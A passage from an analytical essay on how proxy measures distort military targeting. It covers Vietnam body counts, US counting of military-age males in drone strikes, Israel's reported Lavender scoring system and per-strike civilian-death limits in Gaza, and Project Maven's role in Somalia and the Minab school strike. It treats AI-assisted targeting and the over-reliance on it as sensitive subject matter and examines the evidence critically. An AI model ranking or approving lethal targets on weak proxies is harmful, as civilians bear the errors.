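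Even if they are right about the total, the errors cancel only when the aim is to estimate how many soldiers the enemy has lost. Missing a soldier who died of malaria offsets counting a farmer whom a patrol reported as a guerrilla, but a civilian has still been killed. The total also doesn't show which units were killing civilians, so a headquarters could be satisfied that the total was accurate while rewarding the worst of those units with promotions.

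Askonas argues that a perfectly accurate count would not have saved the strategy. MACV collected more than 180 measures but had no good way to decide which mattered. It also badly underestimated the losses North Vietnam would accept and how far the enemy could limit them by refusing to fight.

Attrition also required an estimate of enemy strength, which MACV manipulated. In 1967 its published total was 297,000, while its own analysts' lowest defensible figures implied a total well over 400,000. Abrams and General William Westmoreland, then his superior, feared the reaction of the press and suggested leaving out the part-time militias. The October total left out both the militias and political staff, although troops in the field could count dead villagers as enemy soldiers. It fell to 235,852, from 295,840 the month before.

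### Military-age men and drone strikes

In Vietnam, an officer who reported dead civilians as enemy soldiers was filing a false report. The United States later reportedly adopted a counting method that could produce similar errors without anyone lying. In May 2012, Jo Becker and Scott Shane, citing several administration officials, reported in the *New York Times* that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a drone strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved after their deaths that they were innocent.

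The reported method uses a proxy to measure harm itself, treating age and sex as indicators of membership in an armed group. Suppose a strike kills two known fighters, five unidentified men, a woman and two children. The method would record seven combatants and three civilians. A record that reflected the uncertainty about the five men would give a range of three to eight civilian deaths. A limit of three civilian deaths would therefore appear to have been met, even though the strike might have killed as many as eight.

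The presumption matters most in signature strikes, in which the attackers choose people by patterns of behaviour without confirming who they are. To correct the record, someone would have to identify these men after their deaths, and the attacker has little reason to do so.

The White House rejected this description in a fact sheet in May 2013. It said that males of military age may be non-combatants and that not all of those near a target were deemed combatants. Both accounts could be true, because the practice that Becker and Shane described made an exception for men whom later intelligence cleared. The denial leaves open how analysts recorded a man about whom they had no information.

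In 2016 the US Director of National Intelligence estimated that 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities had killed between 64 and 116 non-combatants from 2009 to 2015. Estimates by non-governmental organisations ranged from about 200 to about 900. The government said it had intelligence that those organisations lacked. Counting rules are another possible reason for the gap, but outsiders can't tell how much of it they explain without knowing how each person killed was classified.

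### Whether numbers displace judgement

In *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026), Dorsey traces the use of numbers in targeting from the Vietnam War to current decision-support systems. She argues that relying too heavily on computational models may displace the judgement that proportionality requires and make civilian harm seem normal.

Like the ICRC, Dorsey starts from the point that a commander has to judge proportionality afresh for each attack. Numbers capture only part of what the commander has to consider. For example, estimates of civilian harm often omit secondary explosions, and people easily come to treat whatever is missing as unimportant. Dorsey calls this the quantification fallacy, or the McNamara fallacy.

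She also worries about anchoring, the tendency of an initial figure to pull later judgements towards it. Her main example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed a superior's approval. She discusses the view of Geoffrey Corn, a scholar of the law of war, that these values only determined who had to make the decision and were never meant to define lawful harm. Dorsey accepts this but thinks a commander may still come to see any number below the cut-off as acceptable. The commander should first take every feasible precaution and weigh proportionality only for the harm that remains, but with a cut-off already set, he may be tempted to start by asking whether the expected deaths fall below it. Software worsens the problem by producing more recommendations and leaving less time to question each one.

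That is plausible, but Dorsey supports it more with history and legal argument than with measurements of how commanders decide. The study she cites on lost skill is about doctors, who became worse at detecting cancer after working with AI support. She doesn't compare commanders who received casualty estimates with those who didn't.

The case of the merchant ships counts against a general suspicion of numbers. People had argued for nearly a year about whether the guns were worthwhile before a table of results settled the question. The 4% figure was misleading, but it was corrected by another figure. Judgement was still needed to choose the right thing to count, because that choice depended on remembering what the guns were for.

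But a commander judging proportionality has to decide whether a planned strike on a particular house would be excessive, and an average over many attacks can't settle that. The British could use such an average because they were deciding whether guns were worth fitting across many ships. They could also compare the cost of guns with the cost of ships, whereas there is no agreed unit for weighing civilian deaths against military advantage. And they didn't need a gunner's report to know whether his ship had sunk, while a headquarters in Saigon usually had to rely on a unit's own report of who was dead.

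The ships also belonged to the side doing the counting. When the losses fell on others, a measure could leave out the harm to people, as one in Morse and Kimball's own book does. To compare bombing cities with bombing ships, they suggest measuring the man-months the enemy would need to replace munitions and rebuild factories or ships. They say that destroying housing is perhaps less important, unless it makes munitions workers less efficient. This measure may well have been better than the monetary value they rejected, but the people inside the houses counted only as labour, so making it more accurate would have improved the bombing without protecting them.

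Dorsey recommends that armies estimate civilian harm before an attack, measure the same kinds of harm afterwards, and use the difference to correct later estimates. This is close to what the British analysts did, and it could reveal that a planning tool regularly predicts two civilian deaths when five civilians die. But it can't work if the army decides who was a civilian by the method that Becker and Shane described. Three of those five might be men whom nobody identified, so the army wouldn't count them as civilians and the tool's prediction would look accurate.

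## Gaza: Lavender and the limit on civilian deaths per target

On 7 October 2023, militants led by Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took about 250 hostages. Israel responded by bombing Gaza. Six months later the news site +972 and its Hebrew-language sister, Local Call, reported that software called Lavender had marked many of the people Israel tried to kill. +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024) relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and worked with AI target selection.

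The Israeli military (IDF) rejects most of this account. It describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts organise intelligence, and says that people identify every target and decide on every strike (IDF, 2024). *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation of the same campaign, supports parts of both accounts. Its reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials.

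### A score for almost everyone

In earlier wars, the army used the term "human target" for a senior militant whom it might bomb at home even with civilians present. Officers checked his rank, found his address and worked out when he was there, which was feasible for a few dozen men. After 7 October, according to +972's sources, the army extended the term to every member of Hamas's military wing. There were tens of thousands of them, and Israel had not routinely tracked the junior ones.

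Developers reportedly gave Lavender data on known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an allied group, and it searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people for similar characteristics. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets had about 37,000 names.

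The proxy for membership is therefore resemblance to known members. +972 Magazine doesn't list the characteristics that Lavender used, but it points to a 2021 book that recommends building a machine like it. The magazine reports that the commander of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, wrote the book under a pen name. He suggests characteristics such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. These may be reasonable signs in peacetime that someone is hiding, but during a bombing campaign families flee and phones change hands, so civilians start to show them too. If Lavender used such characteristics, the war made the proxy worse, which is the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

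A source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists said that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry in the training data. A model trained on rescue workers' phone records will tend to flag other people who communicate like rescue workers. Officers said that Lavender wrongly marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name and nickname.

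In Woodcock and Rehak's interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Rehak, a computer scientist, identifies the method as positive-unlabeled learning. Developers who use it have confirmed examples of one group, here militants, but no confirmed labels for anyone else. Without confirmed civilians to test the model on, they can't directly calculate a false positive rate and have to check a sample of the names the system produces.

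In Gaza, the demand for targets reportedly determined the threshold, as the number of inspectors did in the invented city. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that on days without enough targets they attacked at a lower threshold, and that superiors shouted at them to produce more. When they defined an operative more broadly, the machine began to return police officers and civil defence workers. Five officers told Kingsley and the other reporters that the military encouraged many intelligence officers to propose a certain number of targets each day. The stated aim was to dismantle Hamas's military capabilities, but for many intelligence officers the working objective seems to have been the number of targets.

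The IDF denies that it does any such scoring. It told the Guardian, which reported the same testimony, that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether a person is one. It said Lavender only cross-references existing intelligence and isn't a list of people whom the army may attack. The Times partly supports this description. Sixteen soldiers and officials described databases, one of them code-named Lavender, that list suspected militants' phone numbers and home addresses.

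A lecture by an army officer makes the denial of any scoring hard to accept. In 2023 the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre told an audience at Tel Aviv University about a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said his unit ranked the results and determined the threshold. The army had used the system in 2021, and +972 doesn't report that he called it Lavender, but he was clearly talking about software that scores people. A database that stores a score for each person would fit both his description and the army's.

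### What "10% wrong" means for 37,000 people

About two weeks into the war, according to +972's sources, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without checking why it had marked each person.

The staff sampled people whom the system had already selected, so the remaining 10% is the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, or 3,700 of 37,000. The false positive rate, which is the share of non-militants who were flagged, would be far smaller, at roughly 0.16% if about 2.25 million people in Gaza were not militants. The 10% matters more to an officer about to approve a strike on somebody from the list, because it estimates the chance that the person was wrongly flagged.

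The figure of 3,700 is a rough estimate. If the sample had 300 names, chance alone would leave a plausible range of about 7% to 14%, or 2,600 to 5,100 people. The moving threshold is a bigger problem, because 37,000 is the list at its longest and adding people with lower scores would normally raise the share of errors. If, for example, 10% of the first 20,000 names and 30% of the next 17,000 were wrong, the list would contain 7,100 wrong names, or 19%.

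The estimate also depends on what the staff counted as correct. They reportedly checked for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran ministries and employed police. +972 treats the 10% as people who did not belong to the military wing, but someone could be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to that wing. If the staff used the term "operative" as loosely as the developers reportedly did, they would have marked a civil defence worker as a correct result. The number of people on the list who weren't fighters could then be well above 3,700.

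Some errors happened after the check. The army located people by their phones, so the phone was a proxy for the person. B. said the most common cause of mistakes was that a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or just some other man. Checking whether the original owner belonged to Hamas wouldn't reveal that somebody else now carried his phone.

Not everyone on the list died. An estimated 3,700 people were wrongly exposed to attack, but nobody has published how many of them Israel killed.

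B. defended the approach, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, because a grieving analyst working alone might well be wrong more than one time in ten. To test it, the army would have had to give analysts and Lavender the same cases and compare their errors, but none of the officers mentions such a test. The reported check treated human judgement as correct and compared Lavender with it, so it could not show which made fewer mistakes.

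### Twenty seconds to check a name

B. said that once the army had approved the lists, he spent about 20 seconds reviewing each junior target and did dozens a day. He listened to a voice to check that the person was a man, since the military wings had no women and a female target was probably a mistake. Like the American counting method for drone strikes, this check used a person's sex as evidence of membership. It could detect that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that Lavender had marked a civilian man by mistake.

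At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Spending half an hour on each would take 18,500 hours, or just over nine days for 200 analysts working ten-hour days. According to Kingsley, hundreds of intelligence officers were looking for targets. They had other work, and a proper investigation may take much longer than half an hour, but the army could have spent more than 20 seconds on each name without doing a full investigation. One source who defended the short check told +972 that a junior militant wasn't worth the manpower.

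The IDF says its rules forbid identifying a person as a target solely because he appears in Lavender. Under those rules, an analyst has to examine the intelligence independently, an authorised intelligence officer has to approve the target, and a commander separately decides whether to strike.

At least eight officers told the Times that practice varied between units. Some said they confirmed a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, being listed by Lavender was enough. The IDF replied that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. The Times's reporting is perhaps the best evidence on the question, since differences between units would explain how one officer could honestly describe careful checks while another described none. It doesn't show how many strikes came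 from each kind of unit.

Elliott, a war crimes researcher who once served in the Australian infantry, reached a similar view in *Expedient or Reckless?* in April 2024, before the Times published. He suggests that the IDF correctly describes what its tools are for and how targeting is supposed to work, while the anonymous officers describe how colleagues actually used the tools after 7 October. As evidence, he cites the IDF's own announcements that it struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty to review them.

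That works out at about 17 minutes of a lawyer's time per target, which is hurried but far longer than 20 seconds. Some of the targets were probably on file before the war. Cox, a former US military lawyer, replied to Elliott that armies don't need a lawyer to review every file, and that anonymous sources may be biased or know only part of what happened. He thinks the same facts are consistent with an army that used technology to comply with the law. Elliott answered that on 8 October Israel had no troops in Gaza who needed urgent protection, so it could have slowed down.

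Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024) concludes that Israel's digital tools appear to rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, in ways that could breach the duties of distinction and precaution. It also concludes that if soldiers acted on the tools' output without enough checking, as reported, and civilians came to harm, Israel violated the laws of war. The organisation used official statements, material published by the IDF, media reports and interviews with experts and journalists, so its conclusions are not fully independent of +972's reporting. It said it could not document when or where the army used the tools, or what other intelligence the army consulted alongside them. It sent the IDF detailed questions in May 2024 and had received no reply by September.

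### Striking people at home

Lavender reportedly selected the targets, but other software influenced who was near them when they were bombed. A program called Where's Daddy? tracked people on the list and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family's home. According to +972 Magazine, homes were convenient because the army could link almost everyone in Gaza to an address. Fighters are harder to locate in tunnels or on the move. The officers said the army therefore often bombed men in houses where no military activity was taking place.

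One of them, A., gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians, most of whom would usually be women and children. Suppose the army carries out 100 such strikes, ten of the marked men are civilians, and everyone in each house dies. The strikes kill 90 militants and 1,010 civilians. If a perfect classifier prevented the ten mistaken strikes, the other 90 would still kill 900 civilians. If the army instead kept the imperfect classifier but struck each man when he was alone, it would kill ten civilians. A.'s example is not an estimate of the average strike, but it shows why the 10% error rate is a small part of the risk to civilians when the army bombs homes.

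The choice of weapon also affected the neighbours. Three officers said that the army used only unguided bombs on junior militants, to save more expensive ones. One said that it would therefore not attack a junior militant who lived in a high-rise, because killing him there would take an expensive bomb that could destroy a single floor. An unguided bomb would bring down the whole of a building with only a few storeys. A family's risk thus depended partly on the height of its building and the price of a bomb, which were unrelated to how dangerous the target was.

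The IDF "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. It says that Hamas places its fighters and weapons among civilians, that the IDF chooses munitions partly on humanitarian grounds, and that the clear majority of those it used were precision-guided. All of this could be true even if the army bombed many junior militants at home. The Times reports that an order on 7 October allowed officers to do so. Before that, they could target such men only when they were alone outside.

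The Times also describes two attempts to kill Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Islamic Jihad. In 2014 the army phoned two neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the house, and everyone got out, including al-Najjar. In October 2023 it gave no warning. His brother said the strike killed al-Najjar and 20 members of his extended family. The order of 7 October had made warning projectiles optional, and officers said the army rarely used them after that.

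The Gospel, a third tool, suggests buildings and other objects as targets. The people inside don't need suspicious scores of their own, so its output can expose residents no analyst has looked at. The IDF says an analyst must examine the basis for each suggestion and an authorised officer must approve it. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports the military's claim that the Gospel reduced civilian casualties. Better information about buildings could make an individual strike safer, but total casualties can still rise if there are many more strikes. Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023.

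### The limit on civilian deaths

In place of a separate judgement on each junior militant, +972's sources said, the army set a fixed number of civilians whom it was permissible to kill alongside him. One officer put the number at 20 and another at 15. The Times later reported a written order that set 20 for each strike, and its reporters verified the orders they describe with officers who knew their contents. Together the two investigations give this sequence:

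| Date | Reported limit | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Often zero, sometimes 5, rarely 10 or more | Kingsley |
| 7 October 2023 | 20 per strike | Kingsley |
| 8 October 2023 | A further limit of 500 a day across all strikes | Kingsley |
| 10 October 2023 | No daily limit | Kingsley |
| First weeks of the war | 15 or 20 per junior militant, with a temporary cut to 5 | +972 Magazine |
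| 5 November 2023 | Special permission for more than 10 when the target is low-ranking and poses no imminent threat to troops | Kingsley |

Both investigations report that in rare cases the army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths to kill a single Hamas commander. Four officers involved in target selection told the Times that such strikes needed approval from senior generals or sometimes political leaders. One of +972's sources said the army calculated how many deaths were acceptable for a brigade commander and how many for a battalion commander. For comparison, an American general who helped run the air war against the Islamic State group said that his limit for a low-level commander was typically zero, and that the limit for Osama bin Laden would have been 30.

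The IDF says it weighs military advantage against expected civilian harm for each strike and never by category. It acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said its forces had consistently complied with the law. A limit of 20 civilian deaths is compatible in principle with case-by-case assessment if the limit only determines who may approve a strike, as Corn says of casualty cut-off values. The dispute is about whether officers still rejected strikes below the limit when the expected deaths were excessive for the target. A. told +972 that in practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist."

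B. said that during the temporary cut to a limit of five, it became really difficult to attack, because the army couldn't bomb a house if the whole family was home. A house like A.'s, with ten civilians, was well within the limit of 20, so the limit gave the officer no reason to wait until some of them had left.

The short-lived daily limit of 500 civilians was a rare attempt to cap total harm as well as harm per strike. It would have allowed 25 strikes a day at the per-strike limit of 20. Officials described it as a precaution, but Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point whom the Times consulted, thought mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota. Without it, only the supply of targets and bombs restricted the number of strikes within the limit of 20. Before Lavender, investigating each man was slow, which kept the supply of targets small. One officer said that if an attack fell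 through, he moved on to the next target because there were another 36,000.

These limits show how many civilian deaths the army allowed per target, not how many occurred. Multiplying 37,000 names by 20 gives 740,000, nearly a third of Gaza's population, while the Gaza health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths of every kind by May 2025. The army didn't strike everyone on the list, and many strikes must have killed fewer people than the rules allowed. In one attack on a brigade commander, a source said that the army had authorised about 300 civilian deaths. A resident recalled about 50 bodies on the first day, though people kept digging for several more days.

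Some strikes came close to the limit or passed it. The monitoring group Airwars, whose data Kingsley cites, documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. That was almost five times as many as it had recorded in any comparable period anywhere since its founding a decade earlier.

A strike approved within the limit could also kill far more people than the limit allowed, because the limit applied to an estimate. In the most careful cases, officers traced the phones of a building's residents or listened through the target's own phone. More often, according to 17 soldiers and officials, they used a simple model. The army divided Gaza into 620 sectors, compared phone use in each with pre-war levels, and assumed that every building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. If phone use had fallen by 80%, the model would estimate that about three people remained in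 a house that had 16 residents before the war.

On 16 November 2023 Israel struck a house while trying to destroy a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived there, but dozens of relatives had moved in after the war began. Two surviving brothers said that 52 people were inside and at least 42 died. Because the surrounding district had largely emptied, the model would have estimated that only a handful of people were inside. People who flee often crowd into relatives' homes, so a few houses can be full in a mostly empty district. Phones also disconnected whenever the power or the network failed, which would have made an occupied area look deserted.

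Human Rights Watch found some independent support for this part of the account. In May 2024 it discovered that the source code of the IDF's evacuation website contained data that appeared to come from systems for monitoring people's movements and projecting civilian harm in particular areas.

Officers from the US Joint Special Operations Command repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model, and analysts in Israel's own air force asked for more drone surveillance. The army could have tested the estimates by counting the dead, as Dorsey recommends. Eleven officers told the Times that the army rarely tried to count them in its reviews after strikes.

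### The civilian share of the dead

The best available evidence on the overall share of civilians among the dead comes from a classified army intelligence database. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian in August 2025, reports that in May 2025 the database listed 7,330 named militants as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, about 8,900 in all. *Revealed* (Graham-Harrison and Abraham, 2025) reports that, by these figures, five in six of the dead were civilians.

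This is a subtraction, and the result depends on who counts as a militant. It treats everyone whom the database doesn't name as a civilian, the reverse of the reported American practice with unidentified men in drone strikes. Intelligence sources said that the true number of dead militants was probably higher, because the database leaves out fighters whom nobody could identify and men who fought without belonging to either group. On the other side, the health ministry may have missed many thousands of deaths. Applying several of the available counts to the same 53,000 deaths gives:

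| Count of dead militants | Number | Implied civilian share |
|---|---|---|
| Named and certain | 7,330 | 86% |
| Named, certain or probable | 8,900 | 83% |
| Army's Southern Command, late 2024, without names | 17,000 | 68% |
| Israel's chief of staff, January 2025 | 20,000 | 62% |

Even the highest of these counts implies that most of the dead were civilians. It is also one of the least reliable. An official security source said that the earlier totals relied largely on commanders' reports of how many terrorists they had killed, the same weakness as the American body count in Vietnam. An intelligence source who accompanied ground forces said that the brigade's claims, if believed, meant it had killed 200% of the Hamas operatives in its area. Three sources said that the commander of Unit 8200 circulated a daily "war dashboard" of militants killed and presented it as a measure of success.

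In its first reply about the database, the IDF described how it counts dead militants and didn't dispute the figures. In a second reply three weeks later, it said the figures were incorrect and did not reflect the data in its systems, but it didn't say what the correct figures were.

The war continued after the database figures were taken. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu* ("The genocidal Israeli army", 2026), an openly partisan piece from Turkey's state broadcaster, gives the health ministry's toll as more than 72,000 by February 2026. It also summarises a later +972 investigation, which reportedly found that the army recorded as a terrorist anyone who died after an algorithm had marked them. If such records reached the intelligence database, its count of 8,900 militants includes some civilians. However, sources familiar with the database say that each confirmed death is linked to a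 specific piece of intelligence.

The database also lists 47,653 people as active members of the two military wings, so 37,000 is not an implausible number of suspects. But the civilian share of deaths can't be used to tell whether Lavender marked the right 37,000. The 53,000 deaths cover 19 months of shelling, ground fighting and air strikes, while one of +972's sources said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. To find out how many people died because of Lavender, an investigator would need the file on each strike, with the target's score, the threshold that day, the checks an analyst made and the number of civilians the army expected to kill. The investigator would also need a count of who died, which the army seldom made.

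## Project Maven: Somalia and the Minab school

Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme for targeting, deals mostly with objects and places, whereas the software in Gaza reportedly scored people. Maven's users can therefore be right about who the enemy is but wrong about who is in a car or what is at an address.

The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 with Google as a partner. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing the work. Google withdrew in 2018, and the data firm Palantir took over.

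### What Maven detects, combines and ranks

Contractors trained Maven's computer-vision models on drone video and other imagery to detect things such as vehicles and people. Palantir's Maven Smart System maps those detections alongside data from radar, intercepted signals and other sources, with more than 150 data inputs in all. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about Maven, compares it to "Google Earth for war" in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. Each white dot on the map comes with coordinates, elevation, and information about what is there and whether it is friend or foe. The software can also suggest targets, help staff rank them and match each one with a weapon.

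Accounts differ on how much AI contributes to ranking targets. Military Times reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude scans and summarises documents, and says language models are far from being able to make targeting decisions. In both accounts a person approves the strike, so Maven is a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon.

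A correct detection can still lead to a wrongful death. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State group, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

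If Barakat's account is right, the detection was accurate in that there was a vehicle on the road, but it did not identify who was inside. The Pentagon had wanted to tell men, women and children apart, but Manson says that Microsoft, which worked on some of the early models, found finer categories too difficult and settled for two labels, "people" and "vehicles".

The published accuracy figures also measure object identification. Military Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The models have probably improved since. A model that is less accurate than analysts can still help them if it finds things they miss, as happened at Barisha. But these figures don't measure how often a detection leads to an attack on a civilian.

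### Targets per day and hours saved

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, measures Maven's success in targets and staff time. He says that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months, while in the 2026 war on Iran one person did the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. By his figures, and assuming a 40-hour week, staff time per target fell from between 52 and 104 hours to 2.4 minutes.

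This is a vendor's claim, and it presumably leaves out the analysts who had spent years collecting the intelligence. But officials also describe saving a lot of time. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, reports that staff used to take hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, they used Maven to condense much of that work into several minutes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

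Both measures have the same gap as "violations found" did for the housing inspectors. A struck target adds one to the total whether it was a missile launcher or a school. The staff hours saved may include hours in which someone would have noticed that a target was a school.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached Somalia in December 2017. By then, US forces had been fighting al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group, with raids and drone strikes for more than a decade. Contractors had trained the first Maven models on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan. Manson writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high" there, by which she presumably means the risks to the programme rather than to Somalis.

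In November 2026, Airwars and the news site The Intercept published a comparison of the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives their figures, from which the deaths per strike follow:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
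| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths rose by 54. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the larger number of strikes explains about 35 of the additional deaths. The other 19 or so come from the higher rate. About 11 of those 19 depend on both changes, because they come from applying the higher rate to the additional strikes. The number of strikes accounts for most of the rise whether those 11 are attributed to it or to the higher rate.

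The higher rate could be partly due to chance. The proportions in the table imply that about 9 of the earlier strikes and just over 30 of the later ones harmed civilians. With numbers this small, a gap of that size would appear roughly a quarter of the time even if the risk per strike had not changed.

A bigger difficulty is that the United States loosened its rules for strikes in the same period. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". Before that, a strike there required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without any software. Arab Reporters for Investigative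 Journalism reviewed 884 air operations in four countries and also linked civilian casualties to the rules for authorising strikes, according to Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*.

The "before" period includes about nine months when the looser rules were already in force but Maven had not yet arrived. Comparing only those months with the period after December 2017 would be better, because it would remove some of the effect of the rules. If strikes were already as frequent and as deadly by the autumn of 2017 as they were later, Maven cannot explain the rise. However, nine months would contain few strikes, and the other changes may have come later.

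The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. It concludes only that it found no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is fair, but the looser rules that make it impossible to blame Maven for the rise in civilian deaths could also hide a benefit. Without Maven, 153 strikes under the new rules might have killed 100 people.

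The death toll is also uncertain. Airwars' two minimums add up to 104 deaths in four years, yet its archived summary, *US Forces in Somalia*, gives a minimum of 91 for the whole campaign since 2007. The archive leaves out incidents with weak evidence, so the higher total probably includes some of those, or assessments that Airwars made later. US forces had confirmed 5 deaths. The Intercept (2019) reported that an Amnesty International investigation had linked 14 deaths to five strikes. The US military's Africa Command rejected all of the investigation's findings in 2019.

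Repeating the comparison for current strikes would be harder because Africa Command no longer publishes complete information about them. Some of its statements give neither a precise location nor a casualty assessment. The Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) counts at least 207 US strikes in Somalia in the first year and a half of Trump's second term, compared with 48 in Biden's four years.

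### How a school stayed on the target list

Nobody outside the military can tell which strikes in Somalia involved Maven. Journalists and investigators have learned much more about one American attack in Iran.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab while children were in class. In March, Military Times reported at least 168 deaths and Democracy Now! reported more than 170. In April the local prosecutor gave a final toll of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks this down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, one teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that independent investigators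 found 157 dead, 123 of them children.

The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. The Guard is Iran's most powerful armed force. US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack, had the Guard's navy high on its list of targets. By 2017 new walls and entrances separated the school from the base. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school had its own website and was active on social media.

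An American analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes that database, called MIDB, as a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody corrected the record.

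The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting staff used satellite imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school. Imagery of that age would date from about 2019, when commercial pictures already showed the playground. Either the military's imagery was somewhat older, or whoever examined it did not recognise what it showed.

Several checks could still have caught the mistake:

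| Check | What it might have revealed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Target vetting, which tests the underlying intelligence | An outdated record | Optional, and it is unclear whether anyone started it |
| Review by civilian-harm staff | Children at the site | Optional though routine in recent years, and nobody did it |
| Computer comparison of old and new satellite images | New walls and entrances | Normally only after a reviewer notices something odd, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for it |
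| Maven, which some Centcom staff expected to flag stale records | The conflict between the record and newer evidence | Palantir added a function for this after the strike |

Centcom reviewed its targets before the war. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting before the first day of a new campaign. But the formal process required very little. The image comparison was particularly badly placed in that process, because it was meant to find changes that people overlook but was no help until somebody noticed a change.

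Centcom's team for reviewing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and the military had decided not to involve such staff in planning the operation. Their involvement might not have saved the school, since the Los Angeles Times says it is unclear whether their usual checks would have raised doubts about the site.

### Human error and reliance on Maven

In March, former officers and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that humans, not AI, were to blame. The base was a fixed target, and the military had probably taken it from a list that people compiled over decades. AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, also thought it was almost certainly an attack on given coordinates.

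This argument about the source of the mistake is strong, because the military had misclassified the site before Maven processed it. A planner with the same record and a paper map could have made the same error. Repeated human reviews also failed to correct the record, which suggests that a slower, more traditional process might have missed it too.

Later evidence complicates the argument but does not overturn it. In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff had relied too much on Maven. Staff entered the school's record into the system with other potential targets, and the site was among those recommended for the first day. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies"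 and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

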